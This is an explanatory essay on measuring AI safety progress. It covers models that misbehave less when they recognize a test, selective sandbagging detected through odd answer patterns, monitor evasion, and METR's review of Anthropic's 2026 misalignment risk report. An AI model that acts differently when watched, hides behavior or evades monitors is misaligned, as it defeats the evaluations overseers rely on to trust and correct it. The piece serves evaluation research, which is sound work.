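Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it takes a situation to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20% of test cases, researchers will measure a misbehavior rate of 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognizes 80%, they will measure 2%. The measured rate has fallen by three-quarters, although behavior with real users hasn't changed. Recognizing a test takes some understanding of the world, so this kind of drop could easily come with greater capability.

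A control group doesn't solve the problem, because the safety technique may itself teach the model what tests look like. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks it is hard to tell whether training made models safer or just taught them to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies publish. The blogger nostalgebraist had a similar reaction to the safety document for Claude Opus 4, and asks in *Shortform* whether a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model would have published anything different. Any safety result that such a company would also have published isn't evidence against deception, though it may still be evidence about clumsier failures.

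Researchers can try to stop the model from recognizing the test, then measure again. One way is to make the test more realistic, for instance by building it from real work. Another is to find a pattern of activity inside the model that separates obvious tests from ordinary use, suppress it, and rerun the test. In the example, the successor's rate would go from 2% back to 10%. Suppressing part of a model's activity can also cause bad behavior by itself, so researchers also need a comparison run in which they suppress an unrelated pattern just as strongly. To judge a safety technique, they would repeat these steps on both the treated model and the control. If the treated model is still better when neither can recognize the test, the technique did more than teach recognition. But researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found, so a good result reduces but doesn't eliminate the worry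 that the technique only taught the model to recognize tests.

A check that needs fewer resources looks for odd patterns in a model's answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on certain ones. They then calculated how improbable each model's pattern of passes and failures was, given the difficulty of the questions. A model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones looks suspicious even if its total score is normal. The check caught at least 80% of the cases in which the extra caution was selective, at a setting that also flagged 10% of normal models. A model that is extra cautious on every question is harder to catch, because its answers look like those of a model that is simply stricter. Detecting it requires an earlier measurement of the same model. The models in this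 test were following an instruction, and a model that hid its behavior without being told to might do so more subtly.

mkatavic, in *mkatavic's Shortform*, suggests that developers write new alignment tests for each generation of models and run them on the older generations too. If a newer model improves on a familiar test but not on a fresh one, its developer has probably trained it, deliberately or not, to pass the familiar one. A fresh test doesn't help with a model that can recognize any test, but it is cheap, and outsiders could run it.

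Ordinary use is the only setting that isn't a test. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on people having used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is good evidence about common, visible failures, but much weaker evidence about rare failures or harm that nobody would notice.

### Several changes at once

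Outsiders can seldom run the procedure, because developers rarely release the untreated model. As with GPT-6 Astra's defense against prompt injection, they can only compare a new product with an old one that differs in several ways. Suppose an attack works 8% of the time on the old product and 3% of the time on the new one. A developer could fill in the missing combinations:

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
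|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8% | 4% |
| New model | 6% | 3% |

In this invented case, the new safeguards halve the rate on either model, and the new model cuts it by a quarter with either set of safeguards. The published figures, 8% and 3%, would be the same if the new model had caused the entire drop. Two more tests would distinguish these explanations, one running the old filters with the new model and the other running the new filters with the old model. For external safeguards such as these, the tests require no training.

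Safety reporting was patchy in 2024 and still is. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that leading companies don't report results for most safety benchmarks. Without the same safety test for both products, we would not know even the change from 8% to 3%.

A developer that worries about releasing an untreated model could let a trusted evaluator test it privately, and publish the scores. This would also help with techniques built into training, where creating the missing versions afterwards requires training again.

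### From small models to large ones

Researchers usually develop a technique on small models, because each run takes less compute, and hope that it works on large ones. Repeating the experiment at several sizes shows a trend, but a trend that fits three points well can still fail to predict the fourth. A stricter test is to use the smaller models' results to record a prediction for the largest model before running the experiment on it. If a technique lowers performance by 6, 4 and 2 points at three sizes, a researcher might predict no loss at the next size. A measured loss of 3 points would show that the loss had stopped shrinking.

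Safety and performance loss need separate predictions, because a larger model may lose less performance from safety training and also be better at getting around it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limitations of its argument about misalignment, including that capabilities and behavior may change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common and hidden capabilities stronger than Anthropic believes.

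### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page risk report covers February to July 2026. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm a misaligned model attempted.

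In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

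METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't run its own experiments. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during that process.

The distinction METR draws matters because the risk of a catastrophe is roughly the product of three probabilities: that a model attempts something catastrophic, that it is able to do it, and that the safeguards fail to stop it. With invented figures of 5%, 0.1% and 50%, the risk is one in 40,000. If the next model is able to succeed 10% of the time and nothing else changes, the risk rises to one in 400. To keep the risk at one in 40,000, the developer would have to make the combined probability of an attempt and a safeguard failure a hundred times smaller.

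While ability is that low, we can also learn almost nothing about the other two figures from the absence of catastrophes. A model with a 0.1% chance of success would nearly always fail, even if it made an attempt half the time. The record of harm would therefore look much the same whether the developer's alignment training was excellent or ineffective. A low rate of observed harm isn't evidence of safety progress unless the model was capable of doing the harm.

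METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities in assessing the model's risk, which Anthropic called very low but not negligible. That argument was sensible then and may still be sound, since a model that can't do something dangerous is safe in that respect whatever its aims. But it gets weaker as models become more capable, and it depends on measuring capability, which is getting harder. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long GPT-5.6 Sol could work on software tasks by itself, and was unable to. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models can automate AI research have saturated, meaning that the models now score too high for the tests to measure the full extent of their abilities.

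Evidence about alignment and safeguards has to come from tests that don't depend on the model being weak. Researchers can count every harmful attempt, including clumsy failures. They can give a model an opportunity so easy that even a weak model could take it, and see whether it does. They can also test monitors against strong models instructed to evade them. If attempts stay rare and monitors keep catching them as models get stronger, the developer has made safety progress that greater capability hasn't yet cancelled.
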